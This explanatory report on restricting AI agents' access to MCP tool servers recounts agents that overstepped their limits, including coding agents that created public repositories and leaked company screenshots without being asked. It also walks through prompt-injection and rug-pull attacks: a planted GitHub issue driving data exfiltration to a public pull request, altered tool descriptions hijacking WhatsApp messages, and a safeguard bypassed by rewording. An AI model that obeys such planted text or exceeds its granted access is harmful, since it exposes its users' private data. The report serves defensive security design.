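# Limiting which tool servers AI agents can reach in sensitive and non-sensitive work

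## Agents, tool servers and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using the tools connected to it. For example, an agent with access to a calendar can move a meeting, whereas a chatbot can only suggest a better time. Separate programs called tool servers provide these tools, and run either on the same machine as the agent or elsewhere on a network. The agent's operator, the organisation that configures and runs it, has to decide which servers it may reach. Each server increases the work the agent can finish, but also increases what it can leak, alter or delete, whether by mistake or because an outsider has tricked it.

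Most of these connections follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA) called it the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) and found it in use in business, finance, law and software development. When the current specification came out on 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so that figure is a poor measure of how many people use it. The number of tools is more informative. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public repositories that found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

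### One request from start to finish

Suppose a receptionist at a clinic asks an agent to move a patient's appointment to Thursday. The receptionist's application contains a client, which exchanges messages with servers. The client requests a list of tool definitions from each connected server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a definition includes the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its inputs. The application adds the definitions it receives to the model's context, the text the model works from.

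The model then picks a tool, perhaps one for rescheduling, and fills in the patient number and the new time. The client sends this call to the server. The server checks the inputs, uses a credential to change the entry in the clinic's booking system, and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The model may then stop, or use another tool to send the patient a message.

The model only produces a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out in the booking system. An operator can therefore stop a call without relying on the model's judgement, either in the client, at the server, or in a gateway, which is an intermediary between agents and servers that filters, authorises and logs calls. The July 2026 specification made calls easier for a gateway to process. Each call over HTTP now carries the tool's name in a header, which the gateway can read without opening the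 message body.

The specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. In MCP documents, capitalised words have fixed meanings, and this recommendation uses SHOULD rather than the binding MUST. The Model Context Protocol overview states that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles, so enforcement falls to whoever builds the application and whoever runs it.

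### Local servers, remote servers and authorisation

A local server runs on the same machine as the agent and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO). A remote server communicates over HTTP and often runs on another company's computers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, MCP's designers first had local servers in mind, with one application communicating with one process on the same machine. A local server keeps its exchange with the agent on the machine, but it is no safer in other respects. It runs with whatever access its host gives it and can make its own network connections unless something blocks them.

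Remote and local servers also get their credentials differently. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional in MCP. Remote servers that support it should use OAuth 2.1, a standard by which a user grants an application limited access without handing over a password. A server refuses a client that has no token, and the refusal should list the scopes (named permissions, such as reading files) that the request needs. The user approves, an authorisation server issues a token, and the client attaches the token to every later request. Each token is valid for only one server, and other servers must reject it. If a later step needs more scopes, the client can request them. Local servers instead take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a key stored on the machine.

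None of this determines whether a particular action is allowed. The clinic's network may let the agent reach the booking server, and the agent's token may include permission to change appointments, but a scope as broad as "change appointments" doesn't specify whether this receptionist may change this patient's appointment. Surapani and colleagues put the authorisation decision at the moment of the call because a valid token identifies the program making the request but doesn't establish whether the person behind it had the authority to perform that operation on that record.

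MCP requires servers to have proper access controls but leaves server developers to design them. The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication, and that those with it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to create, update or delete. An operator who lets an agent reach such a server in effect lets it do everything the server can do, because the server sets no further limits on the agent.

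The tool list can also change after the operator has looked at it. The current specification allows the list to change over time. It also allows the list to vary with the caller's authorisation, which is useful because a server can then show callers only the tools they may use. When the list changes, a server that has declared support for change notices should notify subscribed clients, which then fetch the new list. Each list has a time limit for reuse, five minutes in the specification's weather example, but this limit is only meant to keep the list current. The rules for tools do not require a person to approve a changed definition.

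### Least privilege

The standard answer to excess access is the principle of least privilege. It is one of eight design principles for protecting stored information that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because a program that goes wrong can then harm only what it can reach. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces unintended interactions and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

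Two of the other principles apply directly to tool servers. Levchenko (2017) reproduces their original wording in *Principles*, a set of university lecture slides. One is "fail-safe defaults", which means that access is blocked unless someone has permitted it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because people are more likely to notice a mistake that blocks access than one that allows it. If an operator keeps an allowlist, which blocks every server not on it, and forgets a server that people need, the agent fails at its task and somebody complains. If the operator instead keeps a list of forbidden servers and forgets a dangerous one, nobody notices the mistake because the agent still works.

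"Complete mediation" means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. An operator who approves a tool server once and never reviews the approval relies on the same kind of remembered result.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

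Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but it does not control on whose behalf the program uses that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows why this matters by describing an accident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name any file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

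The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not keep them separate. This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone misuses a trusted program that has more authority than they do. Hardy considered having the compiler check for forbidden file names but rejected the idea because the list of sensitive files would keep growing. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

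Tool servers recreate these conditions easily. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, points out that a server does not automatically receive the identity of the user behind a request. If the clinic's booking server runs under one powerful account, it will treat a request from a temporary receptionist like one from the practice manager. Separate tokens for each user reduce the problem if the server supports and checks them. MCP's security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a flaw in servers that relay requests to third-party services.

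With agents, the person misusing the deputy need not be a user. In prompt injection, the model wrongly treats text in data or in a tool definition as an instruction. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from those that someone else has planted in a web page or an email. If the agent reads a stranger's message to the clinic, the message could trigger a tool call that the receptionist never asked for, made with the receptionist's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. On this view, a better-trained model helps, but the access rules have to hold even when the model follows a planted instruction.

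Stealing data this way requires a combination of three things. In a post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. People routinely combine servers from different sources in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session and can't be judged from any one server. For example, a tool that searches email may be harmless when combined with a calculator but dangerous when combined with a tool that posts to the web.

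The protocol lets a server label a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching outside systems. But these labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. According to the same post, guarantees should therefore come from network controls and sandboxing, which confine a program whatever its label.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to know in advance

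To apply least privilege, someone must be able to specify what a job requires. The developer of a conventional phone app knows its functions and can list the permissions it needs at installation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that with agents, no one can specify this in advance. An agent receives a request in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, so there is no fixed program to inspect.

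In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, to say that the work is done. Once the request exists, the right policy is easy to write. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may access nothing else. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs permission to write, but it may find that issue 745 depends on another issue and that a useful summary has to cover both. It is then unclear whether the policy should allow access to the second issue. Starting again with an empty context would be secure, but the agent would lose what it has learned. Widening access midway means deciding whether to grant more authority while untrusted text is already in the context.

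An operator also cannot simply forbid agents to take instructions from outside, because a tool description is itself an outside instruction and the model could not use the tool without it. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with web pages that load code from other sites. Browsers have had years to develop protections for that, including a check that a script is unchanged since the site's developer approved it, but agents lack a reliable equivalent. Relying on the model to block improper access itself is a poor substitute, because even if it does so 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the 1 per cent of cases where it fails.

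This is a serious objection to tight limits, because people use agents to avoid specifying every step. A rule strict enough to block every misuse will also block some actions that the legitimate task needs, and these false denials mean less work gets finished. But some needs are easier to predict than others. The clinic may not know which appointments its agent will have to move next week, but it can be fairly sure that moving them will not require a server for publishing web pages.

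### Three decisions for the operator

That leaves an operator with three decisions, and it is easy to make the first and suppose that the other two have followed.

The first is which servers agents can reach at all. An allowlist settles this if software outside the model enforces it. According to the MCP post on tool labels, most client applications go no further and treat any installed server as trusted.

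The second decision is which workloads can use each server. A workload is a kind of work together with the data and systems it touches. A web search server is useful to an agent drafting a leaflet about flu vaccination, but in a session that has opened patient records, the same server brings in text from strangers and sends every search query to an outside company. An operator can group servers and data into zones with common rules or, for finer control, grant tools task by task.

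A workload should count as sensitive if disclosure, alteration or loss would do serious harm, so secrecy alone is too narrow a test. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* distinguishes unauthorised release of information from unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. An agent that installs software updates on a hospital's servers could shut down the wards' computers without ever seeing a confidential record. In *MCP Colors*, Willison (2025) describes a labelling scheme by Tim Kellogg that covers this kind of harm. The scheme marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it can perform a critical action, meaning one that nobody would want an attacker to trigger. Under the scheme, an agent should avoid mixing red and blue tools.

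The third decision is which version of a server the approval covers. The NSA warned that a server already connected can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without anyone approving the change. A local server usually changes when someone installs a new package, which gives the operator a chance to inspect it, though Schneider observes that few people do. The company behind a remote server can change the server's tool descriptions at any time, with no action by the user. An operator can pin a server, fixing the approval to a reviewed version or set of tool definitions so that any change needs new approval. But someone else controls a remote server's code and can change it without changing the definitions.

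## The GitHub server that could reach public and private repositories

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed how an agent could leak private data through a legitimate server that was working as designed. GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, publishes an MCP server that lets an agent work in a user's repositories, the folders that hold each project. Some repositories are private. On a public one, anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue (a bug report or request), and anyone, even without an account, can read the pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

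### From a public issue to a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. The user works through Claude Desktop, an application from Anthropic, with GitHub's server connected to the account. The data moves in four steps:

1. A stranger files an issue on the public repository and includes instructions meant for an agent.
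2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues. The agent fetches them, and the stranger's text enters the model's context.
3. The model follows that text and requests material from the private repositories. The server supplies it, because the user's credential covers them too.
4. The agent copies the material into a pull request on the public repository, where the stranger can read it.

The pull request revealed the name of a private repository, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. The stranger never had access to the private repositories and never contacted the user.

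The researchers set up the repositories for the demonstration and reported no victims. They published one successful run and no success rate, which shows that the flow was possible with Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, but not how often it would succeed. Claude Desktop asks users by default to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have refused the third or fourth step. Invariant noted that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching the calls.

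### Why an allowlist would have let it through

An operator with an allowlist would probably have put this server on it, because it came from GitHub itself and more than 14,000 people had bookmarked its code. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the demonstration used no bug in the server, and Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. In Invariant's earlier demonstration with WhatsApp, by contrast, one of the servers was malicious. An allowlist of individual tools would have failed too. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, the developer akhilesharora points out that the user had approved every tool involved. The tools were for reading issues, reading files and opening pull requests, which are ordinary parts of a programmer's work.

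GitHub's server was dangerous because it combined all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private repositories, issues written by strangers, and public pull requests. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison says he had expected trouble when people connected several servers that each supplied one part.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) gives the general rule that users who combine tools themselves have to avoid giving an agent all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. AI companies had fixed most earlier leaks of this kind in their own products, usually by blocking the route for sending data out, but they cannot do that for tools that users combine. That route is easy to overlook, since a tool that loads an image or offers a link for the user to click can also send data out.

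Removing any one of the three parts breaks the flow. An operator can do this in several ways, each of which prevents the agent from doing a different kind of work.

### A narrower token

The most direct limit is a token that covers only the public repository. The planted text may still lead the model to request private files, but GitHub will refuse the request. MCP Website Directory's *GitHub MCP Server Enterprise Configuration Guide* explains that a "classic" personal token with the broad repository scope reaches every repository the user can, while a "fine-grained" one can be limited to chosen repositories and certain actions in them. According to GitHub (2026), the server still shows every tool to an agent with a fine-grained token and GitHub's API enforces the permissions, so the agent may try calls that fail.

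The agent also can't do any job that involves both public and private repositories, such as checking a public bug report against private code. A token for that job has to cover both, which makes the leak possible again. Invariant called token permissions rigid and recommended its own product, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. But the complaint has some basis. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* reports that in July 2026 a standard command for viewing pull requests in GitHub's command-line program failed in some private repositories because fine-grained tokens lacked a permission it needed.

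### A read-only server

GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which would have stopped the fourth step because opening a pull request is a write. In this mode the agent could still summarise issues and explain code, but not answer a bug report or propose a fix, which is much of the reason for having a coding agent. Classmethod recommends combining the mode with a fine-grained token, since the mode restricts only tool calls. The server's own code can also be faulty. GitLab's advisory database lists a medium-severity access-control flaw in the server, which GitHub fixed in version 1.1.2.

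Read-only mode on one server doesn't prevent a leak if another tool in the session can publish. In July 2026, Sasi Levi of Noma Security demonstrated a leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. *GitLost* describes a workflow that replied to newly assigned issues in a public repository and could also read private repositories in the same organisation. Levi posted an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent read a file in a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi got past them by slightly changing the wording.

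mcp.directory's *GitLost* examined the configuration files, which are public, and found that the GitHub server was in read-only mode throughout. The comment went out through a second server. Its rules restricted the agent to adding a comment but did not check what the comment contained.

Several developers objected that this was not a vulnerability, because the researchers had given the agent a token that covered private repositories, against GitHub's advice. They are right that the broad token caused the leak, and a narrower one would have prevented it. mcp.directory replied that any test has to create the conditions it tests, and that real organisations probably have similar tokens because one broad token is more convenient than many narrow ones. That is plausible, but nobody in the exchange had data on how many organisations do.

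### One repository per session

Invariant proposed that once the agent has used a tool on one repository, a gateway should block calls that name any other repository for the rest of the session. In the demonstration, the agent read the public issues first, so this rule would have stopped the third step. The user could still work on a private repository later, in a new session, without changing tokens.

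The rule also does not depend on recognising malicious text. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because that rate is too low for web security. Invariant's rule only compares two names, and it always gives the same result for the same pair.

Limiting the agent to one repository per session makes tasks that involve several repositories harder, such as changing a shared library and then updating the programs that use it. Someone would have to split the work into separate sessions and carry the results across. Software that tracked where each piece of data came from could be less strict, letting the agent read both public and private repositories and blocking only the publication of private material.

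The rule has two gaps that an operator would need to fill. It compares the repositories named in successive calls, but some requests may not name one. For example, GitHub (2026) advertises that the server can search files "across any repository you have access to". The operator also has to decide what counts as a session. GitHub (2026) announced that the July 2026 version of MCP would remove sessions from the protocol, so the application or gateway now has to track which calls share a context.

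### No public input

The remaining option is to keep strangers' text away from the model. In December GitHub (2025) added an optional Lockdown mode to the server. When the mode is on, the server returns issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories only from people with push access, meaning permission to change the code. If the mode works as GitHub describes, the planted issue would not have reached the model.

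Lockdown mode would also have blocked bug reports from all other outsiders, which the user had asked the agent to look through. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) also found, in a small test, that the mode stopped the tester from reading issues in someone else's repository, even an issue whose author probably had push access. The server had apparently failed to look up the author's permissions and so refused the request. Classmethod concluded that the mode suits people protecting their own repositories but not people looking into other projects.

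Excluding public input also does not prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked their agents for pictures of a page before and after a change. GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to a pull request, so the agents created public repositories for the pictures and linked to them. Unlike the two demonstrations, this leak exposed real companies' data, and it required only access to private data and a way to send it out. A token without permission to create public repositories would have prevented it.

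### GitHub's other changes

In August, GitHub (2025) also began checking the server's tool calls on public repositories for secrets. According to GitHub's documentation, these include tokens, keys and credentials, and the check is on by default, so the operator doesn't have to enable it. The check could prevent the theft of a password, but the demonstration leaked a salary and a repository name, which are not secrets in this sense.

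Since December 2025 the server has also removed invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests. This helps against instructions that a human reader would not see, but Levi's request was in plain view.

The same release lets operators enable individual tools. By default, GitHub enables the groups for repositories, issues and pull requests, which together supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub presented the new option mainly as a way to save space in the model's context. It found that loading only three to ten of the most used tools cut context use by roughly 60 to 90 per cent compared with the default groups. An agent that only has to read issues can still do its job without the other tools, and is cheaper to run.

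### The same combination across 1,360 servers

*Mind Your Server* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how many servers offer the capabilities that make up this flow. The researchers took 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and an open-source list, keeping only servers that run from a ready-made package. A language model read the tool descriptions and marked tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Three reviewers checked its answers, leaving 5,666 tools that looked risky. The researchers then ran these in Cursor, a programming application, planting fake secrets where they could, and confirmed the capability in 1,062 tools, or 8.7 per cent of the original 12,230.

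| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Zhao and colleagues counted 370 servers with at least one such tool, 27.2 per cent of the sample, although their detailed breakdown adds up to 368. The true number is probably higher, because about 30 per cent of the servers needed accounts that were hard to open and others did not run reliably. The sample also leaves out servers that companies offer only remotely.

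An operator reviewing these servers one at a time would have found the full combination in only two of them, but picking one server for each capability gives about 1.9 million ways to assemble it. GitHub's server has no private data to leak if its token covers only a single public repository. If the operator adds a server that reads files on the user's laptop, the session has all three parts again, even though GitHub's server has not changed.

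Some combinations of tools work better for an attacker than others. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, nine of them by randomly pairing tools from different servers, and tried each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. A chain of a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail leaked data in eight of its ten attempts. The chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work planner and a music catalogue, and the researchers think these tools had too little in common for the model to use them together. They had turned off human confirmation for these tests, which favours the attacker but is not unusual. According to Anthropic figures they cite, about 20 per cent of new users approve everything automatically, as do over 40 per cent of experienced users.

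The choice of model made a large difference to whether data leaked. The researchers tried the web, file and Gmail chain in five applications with three styles of planted text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of theirs. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not adapt their text to the models that resisted, as a determined attacker would. Levi did try variations, and according to mcp.directory the workflow that leaked was running Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than both models that resisted every attempt.

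## Servers that changed after approval, and what pinning prevents

The server in the GitHub demonstration never changed, but other servers become dangerous when they change after a user has approved them, because the approval still applies. Invariant Labs calls a malicious change like this a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways to carry one out, such as replacing a tool's description, adding a back door to the server's code, compromising a package the code depends on, or redirecting the connection to another host. In each of the following cases from 2025, what ran was different from what the user had approved.

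### A tool description that changed on the second launch

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to two servers. One let it read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to an attacker and offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The user approved this tool when its description was harmless. The second time the attacker's server started, it sent a new description with instructions on how to use the WhatsApp tool. The agent followed them, and when the user sent a message, it sent the message to the attacker's number with the chat history attached.

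The agent never had to call the attacker's tool, because the model had already read the new description in the tool list. Invariant concluded that confining the server's code would not have helped. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the window showed only a phone number and a short greeting, and the rest was hidden beyond the right edge. Some clients showed users a tool's description at installation but did not report later changes.

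This was an experiment, and the researchers reported no victims. They also got an agent to leak the user's contacts by planting text in a WhatsApp message, without using a malicious server. Pinning would not have prevented that leak, because no server changed.

Attackers have since used a similar method. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign, active in August 2026, that spread a malicious server through public pull requests on GitHub. The server offered text formatting and summarising, but after three tool calls it began returning different instructions, which told the agent to look for login keys and cloud credentials. An operator who tried the server once or twice before approving it would have seen nothing wrong.

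### MCPoison and the approved name

A software project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor asked users to approve each entry once and then tied the approval to the entry's name. Someone with permission to edit a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with another command, which did not have to start an MCP server. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's computer every time they opened the project, without asking again.

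The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw to Cursor's developers on 16 July 2025. Version 1.3, released on 29 July, asks for approval again after any edit to the entry, even an added space. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists version 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. According to the security company Tenable, nobody exploited the flaw before Cursor's developers knew about it. That does not rule out later attacks on people who kept an old version.

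### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer unconnected with Postmark published a copy of Postmark's MCP server on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, under the name postmark-mcp. The security company Koi reported that the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address. Users who had approved an earlier version received the altered one as an update.

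This case almost certainly harmed real users, but nobody has published a count of them. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which includes the clean versions. It also reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, users had two days to start trusting the package, which doesn't fit Koi's account of a tool that developers had made part of their daily work. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages, so it had a reason to present the threat as large.

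Pinning would have protected anyone already using version 1.0.15, but not someone who first installed the package at 1.0.16. Checking the publisher would have protected both groups, since Postmark said it had never published its MCP server on npm. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove installed copies.

### What a launch command permits

Suppose the clinic's agent starts a mail server with this command:

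```
npx -y clinic-mail-server
```

The program npx fetches a package from npm and runs it, and the `-y` option skips the installation prompt. Because the command doesn't specify a version, npx can fetch whichever release the publisher marks as the latest. If the clinic reviews version 1.0.15 on Monday and the publisher releases 1.0.16 on Wednesday, a computer that downloads the package on Thursday will run code that nobody at the clinic has reviewed. The new code has the same access to the clinic's email, and the configuration file has not changed.

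A computer that already has version 1.0.15 may keep using it for a while. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scanning the Harness* that npm can reuse a stored copy of a package, and that Docker, which runs software in containers, does the same with its images. Two computers at the clinic could therefore run different code from the same command.

Chi, in *Pin your MCP server versions*, recommends adding the version number to the package name:

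```
npx -y clinic-mail-server@1.0.15
```

### Four kinds of pin

The second command is an exact version pin. Someone reviews a release and writes its number in the configuration, and the installer requests only that release. A range such as "1.0.15 or later" is not an exact pin, because it would also allow 1.0.16. Even with an exact pin, the operator depends on the registry to keep serving the same files under that number.

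A cryptographic digest identifies a file by its contents. It is a short string computed by a hash function, and changing a single character in the file changes the string. The reviewer records the digest of the package or container image they inspected. Before the server starts, software computes the digest of the downloaded copy and blocks it from running if the two digests differ.

Most servers also need other packages, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. Even when the server's version is fixed, it may accept a range of versions for these packages. The operator needs a lockfile to fix those versions too. It lists the exact version of every dependency, ideally with its digest, and the installer uses the listed versions instead of choosing its own. A container image usually includes the dependencies, so the image's digest covers them too. *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance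 of the Agent Package Manager* (2026) describes a tool for sharing agent configurations that writes a lockfile with the version of each package it installs and, where possible, a hash of the contents.

The last kind of pin applies to what the server sends once it is running. It works in four steps:

1. A client or gateway requests the list of tools.
2. For each tool, it puts the name, description and input format in a fixed order and computes a hash of the whole definition.
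3. When someone approves the tool, the software stores this hash.
4. Each time the list arrives again, the software repeats the calculation and withholds any tool whose hash is new or different.

The software should hash each tool separately, because MCP lets a server show different tools to different callers. It should also check every new list, because a check only at launch would miss a definition that changed after three tool calls. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* offers a similar free program that records a server's configuration on first use and requires a person to approve updates. A server that was malicious from the start would pass this check unless someone read the definitions before approving them.

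### Why the whole definition matters

Some software hashes only a tool's description, not its input format. Suppose the clinic's mail tool accepts only addresses within the clinic. The server then changes the input format to accept any address but leaves the description alone. The hash stays the same, but the agent can now send patient details to a stranger.

*SchemaCaps* (2026) tested what happens when a server widens an approved tool's input format in this way. None of the six MCP clients whose behaviour the researchers could determine prompted the user for new approval. The code editor VS Code, for example, ties approvals to the tool's name, so they still apply after the change. Cursor's documentation describes no check for changed tool definitions, although the editor now prompts for approval again when a launch command changes. The researchers also tested version 0.4.2 of Invariant Labs'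 security scanner mcp-scan, which hashed only the tool's description and gave no warning.

A person who confirms each call might still notice an unfamiliar address. But *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications and found that only 37.2 per cent require a person's approval before a tool runs.

### Which pin catches which change

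In this table, "catches" means the pin blocks the change or reports it before the agent uses the changed tool. A lockfile here covers only the server's dependencies.

| Change | Exact version | Package or image digest | Lockfile | Hash of full definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New release of a local server | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the definition changes |
| Different files under the same version number | No | Yes | No | Only if the definition changes |
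| New release of a dependency | No | Image digest only | Yes | Only if the definition changes |
| Same code sends a new description | No | No | No | Yes |
| Same code sends a wider input format | No | No | No | Yes |
| Someone edits the launch command in a shared file | No | No | No | No |
| Remote server's code changes, but its definitions do not | No | No | No | No |

The WhatsApp demonstration belongs in the fourth row. The attacker's code contained both descriptions from the beginning, so its version and digest would have matched on the second launch. A hash of the definition would have caught the change. The hash would probably have missed the change to postmark-mcp, because Koi found that the update changed only the line that copied the emails.

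None of the four pins would have stopped MCPoison. A person who can edit the launch command can also edit a version number or digest in the same file. A definition hash would be checked too late, because the harmful command runs before the client can request a list of tools. The approval has to cover the entire command, as Cursor's now does.

### Remote servers and hidden code

A client can check that a remote server's address and tool definitions haven't changed, but it can't check the code behind them. For example, a translation tool could start keeping the documents it receives without changing its name, description or input format. No pin on the operator's side would reveal this. The operator can run its own reviewed copy of the server, if the code is available, or limit what the agent sends to the remote one.

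A server's address can also change after approval. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved a remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client could distinguish them from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that clients store the approved host and ask the user for approval again if it changes.

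Even when the operator has the code, a pin only shows that it is the approved code. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a tool for extracting text from scanned documents, with a valid signature from the expected publisher and a hidden routine. The routine kept a salary sheet from one call and added it to a later request to a text-recognition service, which was allowed to receive invoices but not salaries. The leak happened in all three trials.

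The researchers also ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and destinations a server can reach. It blocked an attempt to send data directly to an unlisted host but did not stop the leak through the permitted service. Across 91 malicious variants, a list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host but none of the 20 that sent it to an approved one.

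Aun and colleagues propose running each call in temporary copies of the tool and giving each copy only the data that its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this method. The method limits what hidden code can disclose even if the reviewer missed that code, but someone has to label the data and decide which destinations may receive each kind.

### How many configurations are unpinned

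The best available measurement comes from Kapner and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, who examined 2,660 public GitHub projects that contained settings for AI coding agents. Of the 1,063 projects that configured MCP servers, 260 (24.5 per cent) did not pin the version of at least one server package.

The other three-quarters are not necessarily safe. Some may connect to remote servers, which have no package version to specify, and the researchers did not check whether dependencies were locked. Their search also favoured projects that advertise their use of AI tools, and some of the files it found may not be in use. Companies' private configurations could look quite different.

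*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of 9,200 server entries from configuration files and lists the share of pinned packages as a question for other researchers, so better figures may follow. An operator counting its own unpinned servers will have to search in several places, because applications have no standard name for the file that lists them. Majeed and colleagues found that only 30.7 per cent of the applications that use such files used the most common name, mcp.json.

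### Pinning against patching

A pin blocks good updates as well as bad ones. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used package for connecting to remote servers. A malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on the computer that connected to it. An operator who had pinned a vulnerable version would have kept the flaw until someone changed the pin, whereas an unpinned installation could have picked up the fix at its next download. Cursor's users likewise needed an update to be safe from MCPoison.

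Someone has to be responsible for updating the pins, which means following security notices for every pinned server and its dependencies, testing new releases, and changing the recorded versions and digests. If nobody has time to do this, the pins will still protect the clinic from sudden changes, but its software will accumulate known flaws.

A waiting period reduces the conflict for ordinary releases. The malicious version of postmark-mcp came out on 17 September 2025, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed it as malicious on 26 September. An operator who held back new releases for two weeks would have seen the warning before installing it. Waiting only works if someone else examines the release in the meantime, and it is too slow when attackers are already using the flaw that a release fixes. Urgent fixes need a quick review instead,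 since an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

While a review is under way, the operator may also be able to reduce the risk by limiting connections to an allowlist of trusted servers. This would have made an attack through the flaw in mcp-remote much less likely, because exploiting it required a connection to a malicious server.

### Harmless edits and false alarms

Developers often change their servers. Kraishan found that 51.1 per cent of servers with several versions had changed their registry description, packages or remote addresses at least once. In 40.6 per cent, the wording or destination had changed while the identifying names stayed the same. The registry does not record tool definitions, so it can't show how often those change. But these figures suggest that an operator with dozens of servers should expect regular alarms, most of them harmless. Kraishan's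 scan of 14,353 servers' code found no tool descriptions with openly planted instructions, although it could have missed disguised ones.

Staff who receive many harmless alarms about changed tool descriptions can fall into approving every change without reading it. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* proposes sorting the alarms by whether the server's version also changed. If a server moves from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 and three descriptions change, the alarm goes to the people who review software updates. If a description changes but the version does not, the security team treats it as an incident.

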